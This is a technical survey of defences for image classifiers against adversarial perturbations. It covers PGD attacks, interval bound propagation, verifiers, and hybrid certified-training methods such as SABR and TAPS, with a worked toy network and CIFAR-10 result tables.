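# Combining empirical adversarial defences with cheap certified bounds

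## Attacks, defences and proofs of robustness

An adversarial input is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, with a small deliberate change that makes a machine-learning model misread it. In image recognition, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. An empirical defence makes a model harder to fool, and the evidence for it is that the attacks people have tried mostly fail. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer. Hybrid methods combine the two approaches. Typically, they train a network using both attacks and quickly computed limits, called bounds, on how far its outputs can move. A separate program, called a verifier, then tries to prove the trained network robust. Other hybrids attach a proof to an existing model, or run an accurate model alongside one that is provably robust.

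A failed attack doesn't prove that an empirical defence is robust, because a better attack may succeed. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked an image of a handwritten eight from ten random starting points, taking 200 steps each time, and the network still classified it as an eight. An exhaustive search over the same allowed changes then found an image that the network classified as a two.

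Proofs avoid that problem, but they reduce accuracy or take a long time. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compared two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network trained purely against attacks classified 88.23% of the test images correctly, and the one trained to be provable classified 81.55% correctly. However, with up to 600 seconds per image, the verifier could certify the first network on only 1.2% of the 500 images tested, even though the allowed change to each image was tiny.

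### The threat model and the worst-case loss

A claim of robustness needs a statement of what the attacker may do, which the field calls a threat model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the formulation that most later work follows. Each input x has a perturbation set C(x), containing every input that the attacker may substitute for x. For images the usual choice is every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε:

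C(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i }

Papers usually write ε as a fraction of 255 because image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255. At ε = 8/255, the attacker can shift every pixel by up to eight steps, each in its own direction. A proof about C(x) applies only to images in that set, which is an imperfect stand-in for the images that look the same as x to a person. For example, a photograph rotated by two degrees looks the same but lies far outside the set. Mądry and colleagues named richer notions of similarity as a direction for future research.

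A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The network is robust at x exactly when the smallest margin in C(x) is positive. Most networks in this literature use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and for them finding the smallest margin exactly is NP-complete (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*). Every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

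Training works with a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did. The usual choice is cross-entropy. With sⱼ for the score of class j and y for the correct class, it is

L = ln( 1 + Σ exp(sⱼ − s_y) ), summing over every class j other than y.

The loss rises whenever a rival gains on the correct class. The worst-case loss is the largest value that L takes anywhere in C(x), and a defender would like to train on it directly. Since nobody can compute it at training speed, people use one of two substitutes that lie on either side of it:

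attack loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ bound loss

The left inequality holds because an attack returns one member of C(x), and the maximum over a set is at least the value at any member. For the right inequality, suppose a method gives a lower bound, valid throughout C(x), on the correct class's lead over each rival class. Since L only grows as leads shrink, computing L from these bounds gives a value at least as large as the loss at any point the attacker could choose. With many classes, this value can overestimate the maximum loss even when each bound is exact, because the leads over different rivals may be smallest at different images.

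De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, use this pair of inequalities to classify training methods. Adversarial training minimises the left-hand quantity, the attack loss, and certified training minimises the right-hand one, the bound loss. Adversarial training can lower the attack loss while the worst-case loss stays high, if the network only becomes harder to attack by the method used in training. Lowering the bound loss does force the worst-case loss down, but it also trains the network against some dangers that exist only in the bound, which reduces its accuracy. A loss that mixes the two lies between them.

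### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard way to look for a bad point in C(x) is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at x or at a random point in the set. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. PGD moves every pixel by a fixed step η in that direction, resets any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value (this is the projection, Π below), and repeats:

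x_new = Π( x_old + η · sign(∇ₓL) )

A single step of size ε from x is an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method.

For each batch of images, adversarial training runs PGD against the current network, computes the loss on the images PGD returns, and updates the weights to reduce that loss. Formally, the trainer is solving a min-max problem by choosing the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss, with PGD approximating the inner maximum.

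Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with far higher loss could exist. The handwritten eight that exhaustive search turned into a two looks like an example.

Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and the method is still in use. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed the 98 networks that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The most robust of them classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under a strong set of attacks. The method increases computing time and loses some accuracy on clean images. Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the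 network, so a ten-step attack adds ten of each to an update that would otherwise take one. The 98 networks score on average 7.59 points lower on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture.

### Interval bound propagation

Of the methods commonly used to compute upper bounds on the worst-case loss, interval bound propagation (IBP) takes the least compute. It passes the whole perturbation set through the network at once and keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Interval arithmetic dates from the 1950s and 1960s. Gowal and colleagues showed that, with a careful training schedule, IBP could be used to train larger provably robust networks than anyone had managed before.

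It is convenient to store each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. At the input the centre is the image itself and every radius is ε. A network then alternates two kinds of layer. An affine layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants, x ↦ Wx + b, and IBP updates the intervals by

μ_new = Wμ + b
r_new = |W| r

where |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. The new lower and upper limits are μ_new − r_new and μ_new + r_new. The absolute values come from a worst-case argument. If input i can move by rᵢ, its contribution to the sum can move by |wᵢ|rᵢ in either direction, and the sum moves furthest when all the contributions move the same way together.

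A ReLU layer is easier. The function never decreases, so applying it to the lower and upper limits gives the new limits. IBP converts these back to centre and radius and goes on to the next layer. At the end it needs limits on the correct class's lead over each other class. Gowal and colleagues fold the subtraction of scores into the last layer's weights. With no extra computation, this gives tighter limits than bounding each score separately and then subtracting.

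The limits at the input contain every allowed value by construction, and if the limits at one layer contain every value its neurons can take, so do the limits at the next. The final bound is therefore sound, meaning that it never overstates the network's robustness, and a positive lower bound on the margin is a proof of robustness. The calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of the network, so a trainer can repeat it at every training step. Gradients pass through it, so the trainer can also minimise the resulting loss directly.

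### A robust input that intervals cannot certify

A network small enough to check by hand shows what IBP gives away. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two classes:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
margin = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

For the input (1, 0) with ε = 0.5, x₁ can range from 0.5 to 1.5 and x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5. On the clean input, both hidden units equal 1 and the margin is 1.5.

Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are nonnegative throughout this square, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and x₂ cancels out of their sum. The margin is therefore 2x₁ − 0.5. Its true minimum is 0.5, at x₁ = 0.5, which is positive, so the input is robust.

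PGD reaches the exact worst case in three steps. The loss rises as x₁ falls and, at the starting point, does not depend on x₂. With a step size of 0.2, the attack moves x₁ to 0.8 and then to 0.6. The third step would take it to 0.4, which is outside the set, so the projection returns it to 0.5. The attack's output does not certify that this is the worst case, so someone who saw only the attack would know only that one search had failed.

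IBP gives both weighted sums a centre of 1, from 1 − 0 and 1 + 0. Each radius is 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1, because IBP uses the absolute values of the weights. Both sums therefore get the interval from 0 to 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Adding the two lower limits and subtracting 0.5 gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin. This bound is negative, so IBP cannot certify the input.

| Calculation | Margin | Cross-entropy loss |
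|---|---|---|
| Clean input (1, 0) | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| PGD stopped after one step, at (0.8, 0) | 1.1 | 0.287 |
| True worst case, at (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| IBP bound | −0.5 | 0.974 |

The losses come out in the promised order, with the half-finished attack below the true worst case and IBP above it.

The unit h₁ reaches its lower limit of 0 only when x₂ = 0.5, and h₂ reaches its lower limit only when x₂ = −0.5, so no single input produces both. IBP still adds the two limits, because after the first layer it keeps only a separate interval for each unit and loses the fact that both depend on x₂.

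Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, express this as a formula for networks without ReLUs. For two layers with weights W₁ and W₂, the tightest possible interval has radius |W₂W₁|ε, while IBP gives |W₂||W₁|ε. The first expression multiplies the matrices before removing the signs, which lets opposite terms cancel. In the toy network, where the ReLUs have no effect on this square, W₂W₁ is (2, 0) and the exact radius is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Removing the signs first gives (2, 2) and a radius of 2. Subtracting each radius from the clean margin of 1.5 gives the same two answers as before, 0.5 and −0.5.

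Mao and colleagues prove that in a freshly initialised network of this kind, the ratio of the exact radius to the IBP radius shrinks exponentially with depth and polynomially with width. IBP bounds on a deep network are usually too wide to be useful unless the network has been trained to tighten them.

### Verifiers, from cheap to exact

IBP is the fastest of a range of verifiers and gives the loosest bounds, while slower verifiers give tighter ones. Its speed suits it to training, where a bound has to be recomputed for every image at every step. After training, it can quickly certify the easy images if the network has learned to keep its intervals narrow. When its lower bound on the margin is negative, the image stays undecided. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) stress in *Beta-CROWN* that the same is true of any method that only bounds the margin.

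Linear bounds are the next step up, and the best-known method for computing them is CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues. For each ReLU whose input may be either positive or negative, CROWN puts one straight line above the function and another below it. It then works backwards from the margin to the input, substituting the appropriate line at each layer, until it has a linear function of the pixels that lies below the margin everywhere in C(x). The minimum of a linear function over a box has a simple closed form. On the toy network this linear function is 2x₁ − 0.5, because x₂ cancels when the bound is written in terms of the inputs, and its minimum is the exact answer, 0.5. On larger networks the bound is somewhat loose. In 2018 the method took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons. Current versions run on graphics cards.

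Branch and bound splits a problem into cases, for instance one where a given ReLU is on and one where it is off, bounds each case, and keeps splitting until every case is settled or time runs out. With unlimited time it always reaches the right answer, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. Wang and colleagues made it up to a thousand times faster by replacing its linear-programming solver with CROWN-style bounds that also take the splits into account. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, which includes Wang and colleagues' method, placed first in the latest annual contest for such tools. The contest awards 10 points for a proof or a genuine counterexample and none for a timeout, and it deducts 150 points for a wrong answer. Even with these tools, De Palma's verification runs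 took up to about 12 days on a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels.

Certificates can also come from randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, or from limiting a network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input.

### Standard, AutoAttack and certified accuracy

Papers in this field report three percentages. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. AutoAttack accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after AutoAttack, a fixed suite of strong attacks. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the network's answer is correct over the whole perturbation set.

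AutoAttack was created because researchers used to test their own defences with whatever version of PGD they had available. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute many of the resulting errors to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient rounds to zero when a network's scores are very large. In one CIFAR-10 defence, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD failed. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which does not change the network's decisions, made the attack work. AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, one of which uses a loss unaffected by such rescaling; FAB, which is also gradient-based; and Square Attack, which needs only the network's outputs.

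Croce and Hein ran the suite on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. Smaller discrepancies persist in recent work. The top network on Bunzel's CIFAR-10 list has an accuracy of 75.28% there, but *MeanSparse* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports 78.21% under 50-step PGD, a weaker test.

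The three numbers have to fall in a fixed order. AutoAttack can only subtract from the images that the network classified correctly to begin with. A certified image survives AutoAttack automatically, since the proof covers every image the attack could return. The share of images on which the network really is robust lies somewhere between the last two:

standard accuracy ≥ AutoAttack accuracy ≥ true robust accuracy ≥ certified accuracy

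Certified accuracy is guaranteed not to exceed AutoAttack accuracy only when both are measured on the same images and at the same ε. De Palma reports 32.30% AutoAttack accuracy and 32.6% certified accuracy for one network on TinyImageNet. The certified figure can be higher because it covers only the first 500 test images. Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier and its time limit, since an image counts as a failure if time runs out, even if the network is robust there.

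De Palma's CIFAR-10 results show that the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be wide. CC-IBP in the table is a training loss that blends margins under attack with IBP margins.

| Training method | ε | Standard (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2/255 | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| CC-IBP | 2/255 | 79.83 | 69.03 | 63.51 |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
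| CC-IBP | 8/255 | 54.13 | 36.06 | 34.89 |

The certified figures for adversarial training again cover only 500 images, because De Palma found branch and bound so slow on such networks. On this evidence, the adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy at ε = 2/255 could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%. It is probably near the top of that range, because AutoAttack is a strong attack, but nobody can prove it. The hybrid network's range is 5.5 percentage points wide at 2/255 and little more than one point wide at 8/255.

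How much accuracy the hybrid gives up for this depends heavily on ε. At 2/255 it loses about 8 points of standard accuracy and 4 of AutoAttack accuracy compared with adversarial training. At 8/255 it loses 24 points of standard accuracy, and a defender who cares only about robustness to known attacks would do better without it. Both networks in that comparison are small, with seven layers. The best empirical defence on Bunzel's list, a far larger network, has 93.6% standard accuracy at the same ε, almost 40 points above the hybrid's 54.13%.

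## Interval bounds in training and how attacks narrow them

Networks trained directly on IBP's bound loss are easy to certify, but they misclassify many ordinary images. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers found several ways to recover some of the lost accuracy by running an attack during training, so that the interval bounds have to cover a smaller region of inputs or fewer layers of the network.

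### Training on interval bounds alone

Gowal and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

L = κ · L_clean + (1 − κ) · L_bound

L_clean is the cross-entropy on the unperturbed image, and L_bound is IBP's bound loss. Minimising L_bound at the full ε from the start is unstable, so Gowal and colleagues begin with ε = 0, where every interval is a single point and the two losses are equal. They then raise ε slowly to its target while lowering κ, the weight on L_clean, from 1 to ½. As ε grows, gradient descent adjusts the weights to keep the intervals narrow. Raising ε beyond the value used in testing gave networks that generalised better.

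These results were records in 2018. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixel values range from 0 to 1, certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 rose from 80.68% to 91.95%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it rose from 21.78% to 32.04%. On ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, the network reached 6.13% certified accuracy at ε = 1/255, where guessing would give 0.1%.

Raising ε slowly made training long, at 3,200 epochs (passes over the training set) for CIFAR-10. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced the need for such a slow rise to two problems and cut the schedule to 160 epochs.

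One problem is that the intervals explode in a freshly initialised network. From one layer to the next, their average width grows by a factor of

(n / 2) · E|w|

where n is the number of inputs to each neuron and E|w| is the average size of a weight. The factor of ½ is there because a ReLU cuts away half of the interval width on average. With the widely used Xavier initialisation the growth factor is √n / 4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π) / n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

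The other problem is dead neurons. If the upper limit on a ReLU's input is negative, its output is zero for every allowed image, so its output interval has no width. Minimising the bound loss pushes more neurons into this state, where they contribute nothing to classification. Shi and colleagues counter this by adding batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales a layer's values, to every layer. While ε is rising, they also add two penalties, which shrink to zero as ε reaches its target. One applies when a layer's intervals grow much wider than those at the input, and the other when either active or dead neurons dominate a layer.

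On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, full batch normalisation raised average certified accuracy from 30.57% to 32.99%. The new initialisation and the penalties together added another 1.4 percentage points, although the initialisation alone did not help. Training took about 2.6 hours on one GPU, while Shi and colleagues put the 3,200-epoch schedule at about 45 GPU-hours.

The best of these networks reaches 48.94% standard and 34.97% certified accuracy at ε = 8/255, and the method gives 66.84% and 52.85% at ε = 2/255. Training on intervals alone still lowers standard accuracy by roughly 20 to 30 points compared with the adversarially trained networks of the same depth in De Palma's experiments.

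Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that IBP training reaches zero robust training error with high probability when a two-layer ReLU network is sufficiently wide and ε is small enough. Above that ε, their proof gives no guarantee, however wide the network. The permitted ε shrinks with the cube of the number of training examples, so the theorem has little relevance to training on 50,000 photographs at ε = 8/255.

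### Why tighter bounds train worse

Training with tighter bounds, such as CROWN's, mostly produces worse networks than training with looser ones. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.3 with five kinds of bound, and certified each network with the bound used to train it.

| Bound used in training | Tightness score | Certified (%) |
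|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

The tightness score summarises how many images each bound certifies over a range of ε on a network trained without any defence. hBox tracks exactly how neurons depend on one another, but uses intervals at ReLUs whose input may be positive or negative. CROWN-IBP uses intervals inside the network and CROWN for the final output. DeepZ uses zonotopes, shapes that capture which neurons vary together. IBP came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and network.

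Jovanović and colleagues prove that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter bound could never do worse than IBP, because for any given weights it certifies every image that IBP certifies. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, yet its certified accuracy was three points lower. The gap must therefore come from the weights that gradient descent finds, and they identify two properties of the loss that make optimisation harder.

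One is discontinuity. Consider a single neuron that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x is any number from −1 to 1 and w is a weight, also between −1 and 1. For a lower bound on the output, CROWN replaces the ReLU with either the constant 0 or the line x + w, whichever leaves the smaller gap. It chooses the constant when w ≤ 0, which gives a bound of 1, and the line when w > 0, which gives a bound of w. As w crosses zero from below, the bound drops from 1 to 0, although the neuron has hardly changed. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. IBP here gives the exact bound, 1, for all of these weights. A large network contains many such neurons, and their jumps accumulate.

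The other property is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound becomes as a function of small changes in the weights. IBP's bounds change piecewise linearly when the first layer's weights move along a line. DeepZ and CROWN divide by interval widths at every uncertain ReLU, so their bounds become ratios of polynomials. In a network with three weight layers of M neurons each, the degree of these polynomials can reach 6M², or 60,000 for M = 100. This is a worst case, but such a loss can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. DeepZ trains badly even though its bounds have no jumps, which fits this explanation.

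Jovanović and colleagues tested the effect of jumps in the loss separately from that of loose bounds by widening IBP's intervals before each ReLU. With one fixed amount of widening, the network still certified 80.0% of the digits. A variant with intervals strictly narrower than these widened ones, but with a great many jumps in its loss, certified only 57.0% on average, with large differences between runs. They also tried to repair the tighter bounds, but fixing one property often damaged another, and none of the repaired bounds beat IBP.

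This explains why tight bounds train badly. To explain why loose ones train well, Mao and colleagues use the ratio of the exact radius to the IBP radius, which they call propagation tightness. It is 1 when IBP is exact, and 0.5 for the toy network. IBP training raises this ratio. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, it was 0.001 after adversarial training at ε = 2/255, 0.803 after IBP training at the same ε, and 0.977 after IBP training at 8/255. IBP is therefore close to exact on networks trained with it.

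The loss of accuracy comes from the same change in the weights. Mao and colleagues show that for a linear network with two weight matrices, IBP can be exact only if the signs in the product of the matrices follow a rigid pattern. With ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely, and those fix the rest. A network with these constraints can represent fewer functions. In the four-layer comparison at 2/255, standard accuracy fell from 81.2% with adversarial training to 63.0% with IBP.

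In the same work, widening a network improved certified accuracy, but making it deeper than seven layers reduced its accuracy even on the training data. The size of the box that the trainer passes through the network affects tightness far more than the ε the trainer wants to defend against, so using a smaller box restricts the weights less.

### Smoothing the loss of tight bounds

If jumps and bad local optima in the loss are why tight bounds train poorly, smoothing the loss should help. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replace the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over nearby settings, drawn from a normal distribution centred there. In the one-neuron example, this turns the cliff at w = 0 into a slope that gradient descent can follow. Balauca and colleagues prove that the averaged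 loss is continuous and differentiable and has shallower local dips. The distribution must be wide enough to smooth out the dips but not so wide that it flattens the loss altogether.

This average can't be computed exactly, but two methods estimate it. PGPE, an existing method that needs no gradients, draws random changes to the weights, evaluates the loss with each change added and then subtracted, and shifts the weights towards the changes that lowered the loss. It works even for bounds that have no usable gradient, but it needed 256 samples for each update. RGS is up to 40 times faster and averages ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the network. It is not guaranteed to recover the gradient of the smoothed loss when the original loss has jumps, but it works well in practice.

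The approach succeeds at small ε. On a three-layer network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, training on CROWN's bounds gave 36.72% certified accuracy with ordinary gradients and 38.95% with PGPE, while IBP with ordinary gradients gave 37.69%. On a larger network with 281,000 parameters, training on CROWN's bounds with RGS reached 54.91%, compared with 53.81% for the best of the IBP-based hybrids that Balauca and colleagues had tuned on the same network.

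At ε = 8/255, IBP kept its lead on the three-layer network, with 25.72% against 22.19% for CROWN with PGPE. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large perturbations need the stronger restriction that intervals impose on the weights. CROWN's bounds also still take too much computation for the seven-layer, 17-million-parameter network that most papers use, where an IBP-based hybrid reaches 63.24% at ε = 2/255. The paradox is at least partly an optimisation problem, but nobody has yet solved it on networks large enough for tight bounds to replace intervals in practice.

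### COLT: attacking a hidden layer

COLT (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) runs the attack inside the network. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) describe its stages in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*. COLT first runs ordinary adversarial training on the whole network. It then fixes the early layers and computes a zonotope that contains every value their outputs can take over the perturbation set. PGD searches that zonotope for the hidden values that most increase the loss, and the remaining layers train on those values. COLT then fixes more layers and repeats the process.

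The point that PGD finds in the hidden layer need not correspond to any real image, because the zonotope can include values that no allowed input produces. Training on such points makes the later layers robust to the looseness of the earlier layers' bounds. The training loss can be higher or lower than the worst-case loss, because the zonotope's excess size raises it, but PGD may lower it by missing the worst point.

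The toy network shows the benefit of using zonotopes here. A zonotope captures the dependence of both h₁ and h₂ on x₂, so an attack within it finds a smallest margin of 0.5, the true value. An attack within the interval box for the same pair would set both units to 0, which no input can do, and return −0.5.

COLT's weakness is that no gradient passes from the attack point back to the bounds, so the early layers never learn to produce narrow bounds and only the later layers learn to tolerate wide ones. Fast verifiers cannot certify the resulting networks, so Balunović and Vechev used mixed-integer programming, which is exact but very slow. The staged training is also slow, taking almost two days for a four-layer network.

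### IBP-R: a penalty on uncertain ReLUs

De Palma and co-workers introduced IBP-R in 2022. It runs PGD on the input over a perturbation set much larger than the target one and trains on the resulting points. It uses IBP bounds only to compute a penalty, added to the loss, on the looseness of the relaxations a verifier will later have to use.

That looseness comes from ReLUs whose input may have either sign. If the input lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph is a triangle of area ½ · |l| · u. The area is zero if either limit is zero, because the ReLU is then linear over the whole interval. In the toy network both ReLUs have inputs between 0 and 2, so a penalty on this area would be zero.

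Because its penalty is weak, IBP-R constrains the network much less than IBP training does. Mao and colleagues report a propagation tightness of 0.033 for IBP-R at ε = 2/255, against 0.803 for IBP. As a result, IBP-R networks keep more standard accuracy, but verifying them takes more computation.

### SABR: intervals on a small box

SABR, short for small adversarial bounding regions, applies IBP to a small part of the perturbation set that an attack has picked out. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, carry out each training step as follows:

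1. Choose a ratio λ between 0 and 1 and set the half-width of the small box to τ = λε.
2. Run PGD over the whole perturbation set and keep the point with the highest loss.
3. If the box around that point would stick out of the perturbation set, move its centre inwards until it fits. In practice this means limiting each pixel's change to ε − τ.
4. Pass the small box through the network with IBP and compute the cross-entropy from the resulting limits.
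5. Update the weights to reduce that loss.

With λ = 1 the box fills the perturbation set and the method is IBP training. As λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

On the toy network, with ε = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the half-width is 0.1. PGD returns (0.5, 0), which lies on the edge of the set, so the centre moves to (0.6, 0). The box then covers x₁ from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ from −0.1 to 0.1. Both weighted sums, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, have a centre of 0.6 and a radius of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so their lower limits are 0.4. The ReLUs leave these unchanged, and the bound on the margin is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3.

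| Calculation | Region covered | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | the point (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| SABR, λ = 0.2 | box of half-width 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| IBP | whole set, half-width 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.974 |

In this example, the bound for other box sizes is 0.5 − 2τ, so it moves linearly from the attack's value to IBP's as the box grows.

IBP bounded only the small box, which covers 4% of the square, so the 0.3 does not prove robustness. It is below the true minimum of 0.5 only because the attack found the worst point. If PGD had stopped after one step, at (0.8, 0), the same calculation would have given 0.7, which overstates the network's robustness. The box covers a far smaller share in higher dimensions, and for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, a box with λ = 0.1 fills one part in 10³⁰⁷² of the perturbation set. SABR's loss is therefore only a training signal,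 and a verifier must check the whole perturbation set after training to certify robustness.

Müller and colleagues explain why a smaller box helps so much. A linear or convolutional layer typically multiplies an interval's radius by 10 to 100, whatever its size, but the effect of a ReLU layer depends on the interval's size. Most ReLU inputs in a trained network are negative. The ReLU reduces a small interval below zero to a single point, but a wide interval reaches above zero, and the ReLU keeps that part. The average output width therefore grows more than proportionally with the input width, so halving the box more than halves the looseness.

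Measurements on trained networks support this. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, interval bounds leave 1.18% of ReLUs uncertain in an IBP-trained network, 3.67% in a SABR-trained one and 65.5% in an adversarially trained one. SABR's training gradient is also better aligned with the direction that improves standard accuracy, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 compared with 0.56 for IBP.

As λ falls, standard accuracy rises, but the share of images that plain IBP can certify drops quickly, even though the training loss used IBP. With branch and bound, certified accuracy rises at first and then falls when the network becomes too hard to verify. Smaller boxes in training are therefore useful only because exact verifiers have improved.

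The small box has also been useful outside classification. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) uses a box with a tenth of the attack radius to train variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this reduced the baseline error from 0.0062 to 0.0054 and slightly reduced the certified error, from 0.0153 to 0.0151.

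### TAPS and STAPS: intervals first, then an attack

TAPS returns to COLT's idea of attacking a hidden layer, but trains all the layers together. In their 2023 paper, Mao and colleagues divide the network into an early part and a late part and proceed as follows:

1. Pass the whole perturbation set through the early part with IBP, which gives a box of hidden values.
2. For each rival class, run a separate PGD attack inside that box to make the rival's lead over the correct class as large as possible.
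3. Compute the cross-entropy from these leads, as if they were bounds.
4. Multiply the result by the ordinary IBP loss of the whole network.
5. Update the weights of both parts.

TAPS uses IBP for the network's early layers, which overestimates the worst-case loss, and PGD for the later layers, which underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. On a small MNIST network, SABR's average error in estimating the worst-case loss was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's.

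Joint training needs a rule for sending gradients through the attack, because the point PGD returns is not a smooth function of the box's limits. Mao and colleagues introduce one called the gradient connector. It passes the gradient of each coordinate of the attack point to the nearer end of that coordinate's interval. The gradient has full weight when the point is at that end, and the weight falls linearly to zero at the middle. COLT has no such link, so its early layers never learned to keep their bounds narrow.

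The separate attacks in step 2 also matter, because a single attack on the overall loss may settle on a point where several rival classes score close to the true class but none exceeds it, and miss another point where one does. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, training with a single attack collapsed when the late part had only one ReLU layer. The attacks need not be strong, since one PGD step gave 93.36% certified accuracy and twenty steps gave 93.62%.

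Multiplying the attack-based loss by the IBP loss makes the total small if either factor is small, so it rewards the network for being certifiable by either estimate. Without the IBP factor, the method produces networks that resist attacks but are hard to verify. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, training on the attack-based factor alone gave 98.5% standard accuracy, but the verifier certified only 17.5% of the images it reached within two days, at an average of 817 seconds each. Training on the product, with extra weight on the gradient of the attack-based factor, gave 97.94% standard accuracy and 93.62% certified accuracy, at 6.9 seconds per image.

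TAPS does not tighten the bound for the toy network. The looseness arises in the first weight layer, so an attack on the later layers still returns IBP's −0.5. TAPS helps only with looseness that arises late in the network.

SABR has the opposite difficulty, because intervals widen with depth however small the input box is. A box that restricts the early layers too little may still restrict the later ones too much. STAPS, from the same paper, combines the two methods. It passes a small SABR box around an attack point through the early layers with IBP, then attacks the late layers inside the hidden box this produces. On the toy network with a half-width of 0.1, it gives the same 0.3 as SABR.

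### Results at publication and standing in 2026

The figures below, for CIFAR-10, are those that TAPS's authors collected from the original papers or measured themselves in 2023. All are percentages.

| Method | Year | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | 2020 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 51.7 | 27.5 |
| IBP, short schedule | 2021 | 66.84 | 52.85 | 48.94 | 34.97 |
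| IBP-R | 2022 | 78.19 | 61.97 | 51.43 | 27.87 |
| SABR | 2022 | 79.24 | 62.84 | 52.38 | 35.13 |
| TAPS | 2023 | 75.09 | 61.56 | 49.76 | 35.10 |
| STAPS | 2023 | 79.76 | 62.98 | 52.82 | 34.65 |

At ε = 2/255, every method that uses an attack beats IBP by at least 7 points of certified accuracy and 8 of standard accuracy. At 8/255, COLT and IBP-R fall about 7 points below IBP in certified accuracy, and SABR beats IBP by only 0.16 points of certified and 3.4 of standard accuracy. Training for large perturbations seems to need most of the restriction that full intervals impose, and the methods that impose the least of it do worst at 8/255.

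The ranking at 2/255 also depends on the network. COLT and IBP-R used four layers, and the other methods used seven. In the paper that introduced propagation tightness, SABR trained on the four-layer network reached 57.7% certified accuracy at 2/255, behind the published figures for both COLT and IBP-R. At 8/255 it reached 31.2%, still ahead of both.

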